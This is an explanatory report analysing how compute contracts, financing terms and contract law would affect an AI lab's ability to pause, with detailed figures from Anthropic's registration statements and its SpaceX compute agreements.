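# Commercial contracts as constraints on an AI lab's ability to pause

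## What a pause is and how contracts can stand in its way

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), work under long contracts. They rent computing capacity years ahead, raise money from investors who are sometimes also their suppliers, license models to partners who resell them, and sell access to businesses. The parties to all of these contracts expect the developer to keep training, releasing and running models. A pause is a developer's decision, for safety reasons, to withhold a new model, restrict access to it, withdraw a model already in use, or stop training. Whether the developer can pause depends partly on promises it made before anyone saw the danger.

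### Four forms of pause

*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), describes examples of the first three forms from the summer of 2026. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT 5.6 at the US government's request. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, and released the same model to the public with filters as Claude Fable 5. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Global access to Fable 5 returned only on July 1.

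The OpenAI delay and the June withdrawal are not pauses in the strict sense, because the government asked for the first and compelled the second. Contract law treats a compelled stop differently from a chosen one. Perez also reports proposals on stopping training. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs called for an international capacity to pace AI development, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated checkpoints on capability.

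Each form of pause affects a different mix of contracts. The table is inferred from the usual terms of such contracts, and a particular contract may differ.

| Form of pause | Computing supply | Financing | Licences and distribution | Customer agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a new model | Minimum payments continue; capacity reserved for the launch may sit idle | Revenue targets may slip | A partner with rights to new models may object | Little effect, unless a customer has a promise of the new model |
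| Restricting access | Minimum payments continue | Lower sales count against targets | Resellers lose part of their market | Excluded customers may claim |
| Withdrawing a model in use | Capacity that ran the model sits idle | Revenue falls at once | A partner may claim a right to keep selling | Direct effect on promises of service and notice |
| Stopping training | Training capacity sits idle, often for the length of the stop | Growth and capacity targets may slip | No successor models to license, after a delay | No effect at first |

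A developer could therefore choose the form of pause that its contracts make cheaper, even if the danger calls for the other. Stopping training leaves expensive equipment idle but doesn't affect customers for months, whereas withdrawing a deployed model disrupts them the same day.

### The promises that weigh on a pause

A minimum commitment, also called take-or-pay, is a promise to pay a fixed minimum for capacity whether or not the buyer uses it. Much of the case law comes from natural gas. In *Prenalta Corporation v. Colorado Interstate Gas Company* (1991), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, explained that the seller bears the risk of production and the buyer bears the risk that demand falls. The seller gets a steady income against which it can invest. The buyer in that case had five years to collect gas it had paid for but not taken. Nobody can store an unused hour of computing,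 so a lab gets similar relief only if its supplier agrees to credit the payment against later use.

Termination for convenience is a right to end a contract without giving a reason, usually after a notice period. It is the simplest way out for a lab that wants to stop. Termination for breach is much less useful, because it applies only if the other side seriously breaks the contract and does not put that right. A lab's alarm about its own model does not give it this right against its data centre supplier. If the pause itself breaks the contract, the supplier is the one that can terminate.

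Exclusivity is a promise to sell through, buy from or license to only one partner. It does not oblige anyone to release a model, but it limits both sides' options if a delay causes a dispute. A lab cannot switch to another distributor, and its sole distributor cannot get the model from anyone else in the meantime.

Milestone financing is investment or credit that becomes available only when the company reaches revenue, capacity or other targets. A lab that misses a target because it paused has usually not breached the contract, but it doesn't get the money, even if no investor objects or sues. The lab may lose this funding just when its revenue is down and it still has to pay its computing bills.

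### What a breach costs

When a party breaks a contract, an American court normally awards money. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Remedies*, gives the usual measure. It is the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, which courts often follow but don't have to. Damages should put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other party had performed, so they exclude whatever the injured party saved by not having to perform itself. If an owner hires a builder for $100,000 and backs out before work starts, and the job would have cost the builder $90,000, the builder can claim $10,000. The injured party also cannot recover a loss it could have avoided by making a substitute deal.

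According to RVCC's *Remedies*, an open textbook, courts generally order a party to perform a contract only where money is an inadequate remedy, and they do not force a person to perform a service. They may also issue an injunction, an order to refrain from something, to prevent a breach. This suggests that a judge would more readily forbid a lab to sell through a rival distributor than compel it to release a model it considers dangerous.

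Shutting down a business can breach a contract that never mentions staying open. In 1963 a New York hotel agreed to use reasonable efforts to give a garage the exclusive opportunity to park its guests' cars for five years. The hotel lost money and closed in 1965. When the garage sued, the hotel replied that it had never promised to stay open. In *407 East 61st Garage, Inc. v. Savoy Fifth Ave. Corp.* (1968), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, sent the dispute to trial because an agreement can contain an implicit promise to remain in business, especially where the other side has taken on burdens in reliance on it. The judges conceded that nobody would run a hotel merely to satisfy a garage, but this did not cancel any liability for damages. They said the "obvious solution" would have been a clause ending the agreement on notice or on the hotel's closure, which the contract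 lacked.

A contract can make a pause expensive without forbidding it. Suppose a lab rents a data centre for five years at $1 billion a year, and in the second year it stops training for twelve months and leaves the site idle.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the lab may stop, but it still owes $1 billion for the year. Paying is one of two ways to perform the contract, so the payment is not damages, and it is not automatically reduced because the supplier could find another tenant. In *Prenalta*, the Tenth Circuit set the sum owed under such clauses at the contract price times the shortfall. A buyer can sometimes challenge the clause as a penalty, but the law firm King & Spalding considers that argument much harder to make if the buyer has a reasonable right to take the missed volume later.

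If the contract instead has no minimum bill but requires the lab to run training at the site all year, stopping is a breach. Suppose the supplier finds another tenant for the year at $800 million, with the same running costs. Its loss is then about $200 million, which the lab owes in damages. That is about a fifth of what the lab would pay under the contract with a minimum bill, even though that contract permits the pause.

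The comparison leaves out other consequences of a breach. The supplier may be entitled to terminate, in which case the lab would lose the site for the three remaining years, and the lab's loan agreements may treat a breach of one contract as a default on another. If the lab had a right to terminate for convenience on six months' notice, it would pay about $500 million and give up the site voluntarily. Under take-or-pay, it could offset some of the cost by moving other work onto the idle machines, or by subletting them if the contract allows. For a real contract, it is therefore usually more useful to ask what the lab would still owe during a pause, and what it would lose besides money, than whether the contract permits one.

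### Why the usual excuses fit badly

Contracts and the general law excuse some failures to perform. A force majeure clause excuses performance when a listed event outside a party's control prevents it. Even without a clause, the legal rule of impracticability can excuse performance when an event that both sides assumed would not happen makes it unreasonably difficult or costly. A change-in-law clause adjusts the terms, or lets a party out of the contract, when new legislation or regulation interferes with it.

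A voluntary safety decision does not fit easily within any of the legal excuses for not performing a contract. The nearest analogy is *Macalloy Corp. v Metallurg, Inc* (2000), decided by the New York County Supreme Court. Macalloy had agreed to buy chrome ore for its plant. Federal environmental officials insisted on a more expensive treatment for the plant's hazardous waste, and the company concluded that the cost was prohibitive and shut the plant. Its force majeure clause listed "plant shutdown", but the company still lost because the government had not ordered the closure, the plant's owner had controlled it, and the other events on the list were of a kind beyond anyone's control. The clause also covered government restrictions imposed after the contract was made, but this one predated it. The company also could not argue that the contract had lost its purpose, since it could have foreseen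 the problem and provided for it.

An AI lab that has published a policy describing when it would delay a model will struggle to argue that such a delay was unforeseeable.

New York's statute on impracticability, *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions* (New York State Senate, 2014), protects a seller of goods who complies in good faith with a government regulation or order. A lab renting computers is a buyer, and what it buys looks more like a service than goods. Courts may apply the rule by analogy, but the lab would be asking them to extend it. Financial hardship is not an excuse either. In New York in 1968, the hotel's losses did not excuse it from its contract.

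A government order changes a company's contractual position, though less than one might expect. The Tenth Circuit considered such a case in *International Minerals and Chemical Corporation v. Llano, Incorporated* (1985). A potash company had agreed to pay for a minimum amount of natural gas whether or not it took the gas. New Mexico then limited emissions from the company's gas-fired evaporators. The company found no suitable way to clean them up, so it switched to a process that used far less gas. The trial court ordered it to pay about $3.4 million for gas it had not taken, even though the seller had sold that gas elsewhere at a higher price.

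The company won on appeal because one clause in its contract reduced the minimum bill when the buyer was unable to receive gas for reasons beyond its reasonable control. The separate force majeure clause did not help, because the company had given inadequate notice, and the judges added that a rule which stops a buyer taking gas does not stop it paying. For a lab, this distinction between taking and paying is probably the most important in the case law, because an order to switch off a model may excuse the lab from using a data centre without excusing it from paying the rent.

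The Tenth Circuit also rejected the argument that the potash company had complied too early. The judges held that government policy need not be strictly mandatory to make performance impracticable, and they saw no reason to reward stalling. But a party loses the excuse if it causes the government action or colludes in inducing it. The company had helped draft the emissions rule and had won changes to it, but the court did not count this as collusion. A lab that privately asked a regulator to order it to stop would be in a weaker position than the company was.

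Parties can change all of this through the wording of their contract. In *Marathon Oil v. Mercuria Energy America* (2025), the Texas Business Court excused a company that failed to deliver gas after a winter storm, partly because the parties had added a sentence relieving it of any duty to look for alternative supplies. The potash contract went further and excused performance if the buyer permanently closed its own plant, on six months' notice. Businesses can thus agree in advance on what a voluntary shutdown will cost. AI contracts could do the same with a safety carve-out, a term that lets a party suspend, delay or refuse performance on stated safety grounds.

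### How the terms reach the public

Most commercial contracts stay private. The main exception is when a company sells shares to the public in the United States and files a registration statement (an S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 601 of Regulation S-K (SEC, *§ 229.601*, 2023) requires the company to attach material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business. The company can leave out contracts that ordinarily accompany its kind of business unless they fall into certain categories, such as contracts on which the business substantially depends. A company with no registered securities may file nothing, in which case outsiders learn about its contracts from the filings of its suppliers and investors.

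Companies often redact parts of the contracts they file. Under Item 601(b)(10)(iv), a company may redact a term if the information is not material and the company customarily and actually treats it as private, but it must mark each redaction. Until 2020 it also had to show that disclosure would cause competitive harm (Troutman, *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts*). SEC staff can demand the full text and make the company restore any term whose redaction it cannot justify. According to the law firm Skadden (2024), staff comments are likely to focus on whether the information is material and whether the company treats it as private.

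*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement of October 26, 2026 included a chip lease and five financing agreements. The redactions included chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity units tied to Amazon's. Readers can therefore see that a milestone exists, but not how long a pause would have to last for Anthropic to miss it. A company can redact a number as not material to investors even when someone studying a pause needs it. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits lists no general cloud service agreement, so readers have to rely on the company's own summary of those contracts.

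The sources therefore deserve different degrees of trust. The text of a signed contract, from an exhibit or a court record, is the most reliable. The *Llano* opinion, for example, reproduces the disputed gas clauses at length. A company's description in a securities filing comes next. The company is legally answerable for misleading statements there, but a summary can leave out the exception that decides a case. Press statements are less reliable, and reports based on leaks or unnamed people are less reliable still, although they are sometimes the only evidence and sometimes right. Inference from how similar contracts usually work comes last. The original text can be unavailable even for a well-known event. The government never published its June 2026 directive to Anthropic, so Perez had to reconstruct it from the company's statement and newspaper reports.

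## Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google, Amazon and Microsoft run cloud services, renting out computers in the data centres they operate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) summarises its contracts with all three. Anthropic had filed three amendments to the statement by November 17, and some of the amounts changed between versions.

### Minimums, shortfalls and exits

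*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the October filing as requiring minimum spending "regardless of actual usage" under all three agreements. The table compares the October figures with those from September and from the November 2 amendment. The September figures come from a confidential draft that reporters saw for Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), and the November figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

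| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, draft reported September 29 | $111.1bn | $110bn | $31.4bn |
| Minimum, October 26 | $114.5bn | $110.0bn | $44.9bn |
| Minimum, November 2 | $121.3bn | $110.0bn | $44.9bn |
| Period, as of November 2 | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 to April 2036 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Average per year | $16.5bn | $11.0bn | $6.7bn |
| Anthropic's exit | Google's uncured serious breach | Amazon's uncured serious breach | Microsoft's uncured serious breach, or undelivered capacity |

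The three minimums totaled $252.5 billion in the September draft and $276.2 billion on November 2. The Google minimum rose by $6.8 billion between two filings a week apart (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In the amendment that disclosed this increase, Anthropic also warned that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

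Anthropic had announced the Amazon agreement in April as a commitment of more than $100 billion over ten years. The announcement did not specify whether Anthropic was obliged to pay that sum or only planned to. The S-1 shows that it is obliged to pay at least most of it.

Google and Amazon collect the minimum through a shortfall payment. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Reuters quotes Anthropic as writing, and similar terms apply to Amazon. A pause would therefore save Anthropic money under these contracts only until its spending fell to the minimum. Suppose the minimum for some period is $4 billion. Cutting computing use from $5 billion to $4 billion would save $1 billion, but cutting it further to $3 billion would save nothing more, because Anthropic would owe the remaining $1 billion as a shortfall payment.

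Whether a pause triggers a payment also depends on how often the parties compare spending with the minimum. If they compare every quarter, a 90-day stop could trigger a payment almost at once. If they compare over the whole term, Anthropic could stop for 90 days in 2027, spend more in 2028, and never owe a shortfall. Zinner adds that "certain adjustments and exceptions" apply to these payments. Cloud suppliers commonly give credit for their own outages, but credit for a customer's decision to stop would be unusual.

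Anthropic has no right to terminate any of the three agreements for convenience. It can terminate only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

The exception for undelivered Microsoft capacity could be large or small depending on its wording. Sean writes that Anthropic can cancel any tranche (block of capacity) that Microsoft has not delivered. Read literally, that would let Anthropic cancel most of the contract today, because it only started in November 2026. That seems unlikely, because the minimum payment would then have almost no force. Zinner describes the right as covering capacity "that was never delivered", which suggests that Microsoft must first miss a delivery. Microsoft told investors in late October that some capacity it rents from others was running late, so Anthropic may be able to use the exception, but it can't count on having it in the month it wants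 to pause.

### What the $895.4 billion contains

In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in total purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up about 31% of that. Much of the rest is for equipment and data centre capacity that Anthropic leases more directly. The September draft, for example, listed about $161.2 billion of leases on Broadcom-related equipment.

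Other published totals differ because reporters counted different commitments at different times. Reuters reported $518 billion in September, for six partners. In October, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put the total at as much as $750 billion by adding chip leases to cloud purchases. The November 10 amendment raised the full total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

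EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments that the full total excludes. Most of this appears to be for capacity on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates that this capacity will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much is delivered and at what price.

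However, Anthropic may never have to pay about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion. That amount relates to arrangements with "exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement", according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Typically, the supplier must first find financing, a site or a regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. Most of these conditions depend on the supplier's circumstances, so a lab that wants to pause cannot simply invoke them.

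That leaves about $681.6 billion that is neither conditional nor currently terminable. If that figure includes the full minimums for all three cloud providers, the other firm commitments total roughly $405 billion.

For a pause in the near future, the timing of the payments matters more than their total. On November 2, Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, which is under 8% of the total. Only $4.3 billion of this, or 6%, was conditional or terminable, compared with 24% of the total. Almost all the payments Anthropic could back out of are due after September 2027.

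Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion of the first year's payments to longer-term capacity from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and others. Subtracting that and the conditional $4.3 billion leaves nearly $20 billion. Most of this probably pays for short-term capacity, mainly under the cancellable deal with SpaceX. If Anthropic paid the three cloud minimums evenly, they would come to about $34 billion a year, but the payments probably start lower and rise as the suppliers deliver more machines.

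The payments grow overall. The November 10 amendment put them at $70.7 billion for the first twelve months and $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030. After the first year, they average about $117 billion a year, some of it conditional.

### Revenue that customers can withdraw

Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Kahn reports that many of their contracts let them reduce usage or leave with little or no notice. About $13.1 billion of the $16.28 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, so Anthropic earns less as soon as they use Claude less.

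In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, which is revenue that customers have signed up for but the company hasn't yet earned. This is about 15% of the computing bills due in the year after September, and some of it may arrive after that year. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. It also expects its growth rate to fall over time.

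Anthropic has been trying to move customers onto discounted multi-year deals with fixed minimums. These deals would make its income steadier and make it easier to delay a new model during a pause, since a customer who has promised to pay for two years cannot leave because the model is late. But they would also give the customer a stronger complaint if Anthropic withdrew the model it is paying for.

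Anthropic knew about the mismatch when it signed. At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said the company has to arrange computing years before it knows how much revenue that computing will bring. It loses customers to competitors if it buys too little and may be unable to pay if it buys too much. Amodei said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

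That planning rule also gives Anthropic some room to pause. A company that can pay its bills after a bad year for demand can also pay them after a pause that costs the same amount. But weak demand and a pause would use up the same financial margin, so Anthropic would have less room to pause in a year when demand is already weak.

### A 90-day pause in three versions

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how a pause would affect Anthropic's cash, but they measure different things and are easy to combine wrongly.

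The $70.7 billion in payments due in the twelve months after September 30 averages about $17 billion per 90 days. This is much more than the $9.9 billion Anthropic recorded for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, partly because it covers capacity that suppliers had not yet delivered in September. The $9.9 billion is also an accounting expense, and companies often pay before or after they record an expense. For a pause starting in late 2026, the true 90-day amount is probably between $9.9 billion and $17 billion.

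Revenue in the third quarter was $16,956 million. The quarter had 92 days, so 90 days bring in about $16.6 billion.

Anthropic's other running costs, such as salaries, can be estimated from its accounts. It had an operating loss of $567 million, so its operating expenses were about $17.5 billion. Subtracting computing costs leaves $7.7 billion, of which $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for matching donations. The remaining $5.7 billion, or about $5.5 billion per 90 days, is an upper limit on cash costs because it may include other non-cash items, such as shares given to staff.

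The net loss is the wrong figure to use here because Anthropic did not spend most of that money. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements.

On September 30 Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.9 billion. It also had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, which the calculation leaves out because lenders sometimes attach conditions to new drawings. Anthropic went public after September 30, and on November 20 it reported receiving about $91.6 billion from the offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, before fees (Anthropic 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) puts the combined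 proceeds after fees at about $117 billion, based on the final prospectus. Adding this to the September total gives roughly $249 billion, minus whatever Anthropic has used up since September.

Some of the new money replaced financing that had already been promised. Google and AMD together paid $12.5 billion for shares, and their commitments to finance Anthropic later fell by the same amount. This change helps Anthropic if it pauses, because it already has the cash and no longer has to meet conditions to get it.

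The table holds revenue at the third-quarter level and uses the higher figure for payments.

| $ billion over 90 days | No pause | One release delayed | Training stopped | All sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to suppliers | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Other running costs | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Revenue | 17 | 17, less customers who leave | 17 | 0 |
| Cash used | 6 | 6 or more | 6 | 23 |

The $6 billion in the "no pause" column comes from comparing next year's bills with last quarter's sales. Anthropic's sales have been growing fast, so the figure is not a forecast.

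If Anthropic delayed one release, customers would keep using its existing models, so the immediate loss would be small. But Anthropic would give up growth. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, so a delay that stopped all growth for 90 days would cost it about that much compared with the trend. This estimate is probably too high for a single model, since some growth comes from customers finding new uses for models they already have.

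A delayed release could still cause a serious loss if a competitor releases something better in the meantime. Anthropic's growth had already slowed in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practice than their rivals. He also mentions claims that AI use dips in the summer. One quarter therefore doesn't prove that customers respond quickly to the relative quality of models, but it is the best evidence available.

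Stopping training doesn't affect sales at first, and it saves very little because the supplier bills stay the same. The cost comes later, when the next model arrives at least 90 days late, and is similar to the cost of a delayed release.

It is unclear how much equipment a pause would leave idle. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, and the cost of computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion. But Zinner puts all computing and infrastructure costs in that period at 55% of revenue, or about $9.0 billion, so Kahn's research figure must include other costs. Serving customers accounts for roughly a quarter or less of either Kahn's combined total or Zinner's. Most of Anthropic's computing therefore probably went into research and training, and a full stop to training would probably leave a large part of its data centres idle.

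If all sales stopped, Anthropic would lose about $16.6 billion of revenue and use up about $23 billion of cash. The cash figure falls to about $15 billion if third-quarter computing costs are used instead of next year's payments. Anthropic could afford even the $23 billion, which is 17% of the cash it held in September and about 9% of the total after the share sale.

Customers would have to move to another supplier during the 90 days, and the larger danger is that some would stay there. If a quarter of the revenue never came back, Anthropic would lose another $17 billion over the following year, as much as it would have lost during the pause. The calculation also leaves out any claims by customers for broken contracts.

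### Whether the minimums make a pause more expensive

Anthropic owes the minimums whether or not it pauses, so they should not affect the decision. Economists make this point about sunk costs, which are costs that no available choice can change. In the table, stopping all sales leaves Anthropic $17 billion worse off than not pausing, and all of that is lost revenue. On this view, a chief executive who says "we can't pause, we have $900 billion of commitments" is making a mistake.

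The argument is right about a lab that has already signed its contracts, but signing them made a pause more expensive. Suppose a lab has Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and computing costs of $10 billion, but pays only for the computing it uses. If it shuts down everything for a quarter, it loses $17 billion in sales and saves $10 billion on computing, for a net loss of $7 billion. A lab with the same figures but fixed payments loses the full $17 billion, because it doesn't get the $10 billion saving that would have offset more than half of its lost sales.

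A lab that pays only for the compute it uses would save billions of dollars in the short run by stopping training, since training brings in no money until there is a model to sell. A lab whose usage is below its contractual minimum would save nothing by stopping, and its next training run would cost almost nothing extra. The contracts therefore remove a strong financial reason to stop, though they add no penalty for stopping.

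In the third quarter Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under more flexible, short-term commitments, and it told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The extra cost was one of the main reasons for its operating loss. A lab that bought all its computing this way could pause more easily, but it would find it harder to make money and would have less cash to sustain a pause.

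Large fixed payments also create a risk of default when cash runs low. A company that owes them can default if it loses all its revenue for a while, whereas a company without large bills would only earn less. After a default, suppliers may terminate their contracts, and the company would then lose its computing capacity too. A pause that makes default more likely therefore costs more than the lost revenue.

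The minimum payments hardly matter for a 90-day pause in late 2026, because Anthropic has about ten times the cash it would need. A year without any sales would use about $93 billion, which it could also pay. At the average annual payment up to 2030, the money would run out after roughly two years, though it might last longer if the conditional commitments no longer applied. Mowshowitz stresses how little Anthropic had spent by October, when it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

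At $117 billion a year, 90 days of minimum payments would come to about $29 billion, compared with $17 billion today. If revenue grows at least as fast as the commitments, Anthropic will have more to pay with, but it will also lose more on each day without sales. Each new minimum it signs shortens the pause it could survive, unless its reserves rise too. Anthropic can still avoid the payments before it signs, so the sunk-cost argument is no reason to ignore this effect when deciding whether to sign.

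Anthropic's legal form does not change what it owes. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. This gives the directors some protection if shareholders complain that a pause cost them money. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft can collect what they are owed under their contracts regardless of the reason for the pause.

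The cloud providers might choose to be lenient. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's shares and Google 13.4% after the share sale, before counting the underwriters' extra shares, and neither would gain from bankrupting the company. But they also answer to their own investors. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum is about 19% of the $578 billion in signed future business that Amazon's cloud division reported at the end of September. If Amazon released Anthropic from the minimum, it would have to explain why that figure had shrunk.

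Competition probably discourages Anthropic from pausing alone more than the contracts do. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A coordinated pause would remove much of the risk of losing customers to a rival. Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments, however, and every lab would be paying for idle machines at the same time.

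### Other uses for the idle capacity

If Anthropic stops training or holds back a new model, it can still use the computing capacity it has paid for to serve more customers with its older models. Anthropic has told investors that future demand for advanced AI is likely to exceed supply and will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". If that is true, Anthropic should be able to sell the extra capacity for existing models.

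Anthropic could also use the machines freed by a stop in training to replace its expensive short-term computing. It already plans to replace this computing as its long-term capacity arrives, and a stop would free up machines sooner. In principle, this could save up to $5.0 billion a quarter, the cost of the short-term computing it used between July and September. A 90-day pause starting in December 2026 would come too early to save most of this, because the SpaceX agreements cannot end before the spring. A longer stop in 2027 could save most of it.

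Switching machines from training to serving customers has practical limits. Some of them may be better suited to training, and Anthropic would have to move its software. Anthropic may also have nothing safe to sell if the dangerous model is already in use and it has no older model it trusts.

During a safety pause, the most natural use for the machines Anthropic is already paying for is safety research. Anthropic could test the model that caused the alarm, study its inner workings or try out safeguards. This work would bring in no revenue, but it could shorten the pause. Safety teams probably couldn't make full use of data centres built for the largest training runs within 90 days unless they had planned for it.

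Resale is the least certain option. Cloud contracts often forbid customers to transfer capacity, and a supplier that finds another buyer does not automatically have to share the proceeds, as with the potash company's gas. Anthropic would need a right to resell or a promise of credit for capacity the supplier sells to others, preferably in the original contract.

Anthropic said in April that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Fewer companies have software ready for those than for Nvidia's chips, so there are probably fewer potential customers for them.

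The most likely buyers of large blocks of AI computing are other AI labs. If Anthropic stopped training because it thought the next generation of models was dangerous, and then let a competitor use the machines, it would recover some money, but the competitor would train the next generation instead. If the whole industry paused, those labs would have idle machines of their own.

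## Anthropic's cancellable computing deal with SpaceX

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion, about as much as its $121.3 billion minimum commitment to Google, but they bind Anthropic much less. After an initial period, Anthropic can end them on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, which none of its three big cloud agreements allows.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026. SpaceX then had more computing capacity than Grok could use, while Anthropic had too little. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (the chips that do most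 AI computing).

### How the terms changed

The announcement did not include a price or termination terms. SpaceX disclosed both in its registration statement of May 20, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). It added an initial period to the terms in its final prospectus of June 12, and Anthropic described a much larger deal in its S-1 of October 26. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June and October versions.

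| | May 20 (SpaceX) | June 12 (SpaceX) | October 26 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25bn | $1.25bn | about $3.1bn |
| Total | nearly $45bn | $43.75bn to $46.25bn | up to $120.5bn |
| End | May 2029 | May 2029 | some time in 2029 |
| First day for notice | any time | after three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest exit | about August 2026 | about November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

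The totals for May and June are calculated from the monthly fee. A draft of Anthropic's S-1 that Reuters saw in September included an intermediate figure of up to $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic repeated the October terms in a filing reported on November 10.

Under the June terms, Anthropic could have given notice in late summer and left by November. Before October 26, the two companies agreed on more capacity and postponed the first date for notice to 2027, so as of early December 2026 neither can cancel. An exit right helps a lab pause only if the lab still has it when the danger appears, and a lab that is short of computing may trade it away.

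Musk has described the deal differently from the filings. On May 28 he called it a 180-day lease followed by mutual cancellation on 90 days' notice, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic From SpaceX's Data Center*. Read literally, that would put the earliest exit nine months after the start, but the June prospectus put it at six months. He also wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

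SpaceX's other customers have similar cancellation rights. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). According to SpaceX's third-quarter report, its cloud contracts typically last three years and have the same notice period. Anthropic's right to cancel therefore looks like SpaceX's usual term, and there is no sign that anyone negotiated it with a safety pause in mind.

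### Why SpaceX did not file the agreements

On May 29, SEC staff asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing the Anthropic agreements as exhibits. SpaceX replied on June 1 that it had made the agreements in the ordinary course of business and did not substantially depend on them, so the rules did not require it to file them.

SpaceX gave two reasons for the second point. If Anthropic left, SpaceX could easily find other customers "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", or use the machines for its own models. Either party could also terminate on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", which SpaceX considered inconsistent with substantial dependence.

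The second reason has become weaker. The parties have since ruled out any notice of cancellation before January 2027. One customer also supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. SpaceX calls it Customer B, and Bloomberg has reported that it is Anthropic. The first reason still holds as long as computing is scarce.

The short notice period for cancelling helped SpaceX keep the text of the agreements private, because a long contract without an exit would have been harder to describe as one SpaceX could do without. The public has only each company's summary of the agreements.

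### The least Anthropic would owe

Suppose Anthropic gives notice under each agreement on the first permitted day. The minimum it would still owe depends on several assumptions:

- SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December 2026, as Anthropic expects, and the combined fee is $3.1 billion a month from then on.
- Anthropic pays the full fee during the notice period and no termination charge. SpaceX's letter to the SEC supports this for the June terms, but the October summary doesn't address it.
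- Neither party can give notice until the initial period has ended. If Anthropic could give notice earlier, to take effect when the period ends, it would owe less.

The S-1 summary gives the months in which the initial periods end but not the days, and it doesn't divide the fee between the two agreements, so the table shows a range. The table counts all fees from January 1, 2027 until both agreements have ended.

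| Share of the $3.1bn monthly fee | Periods end on the first of the month | Periods end on the last of the month |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all in the January agreement | $9.3bn | $12.4bn |
| Half in each | $12.4bn | $15.5bn |
| Nearly all in the March agreement | $15.5bn | $18.6bn |

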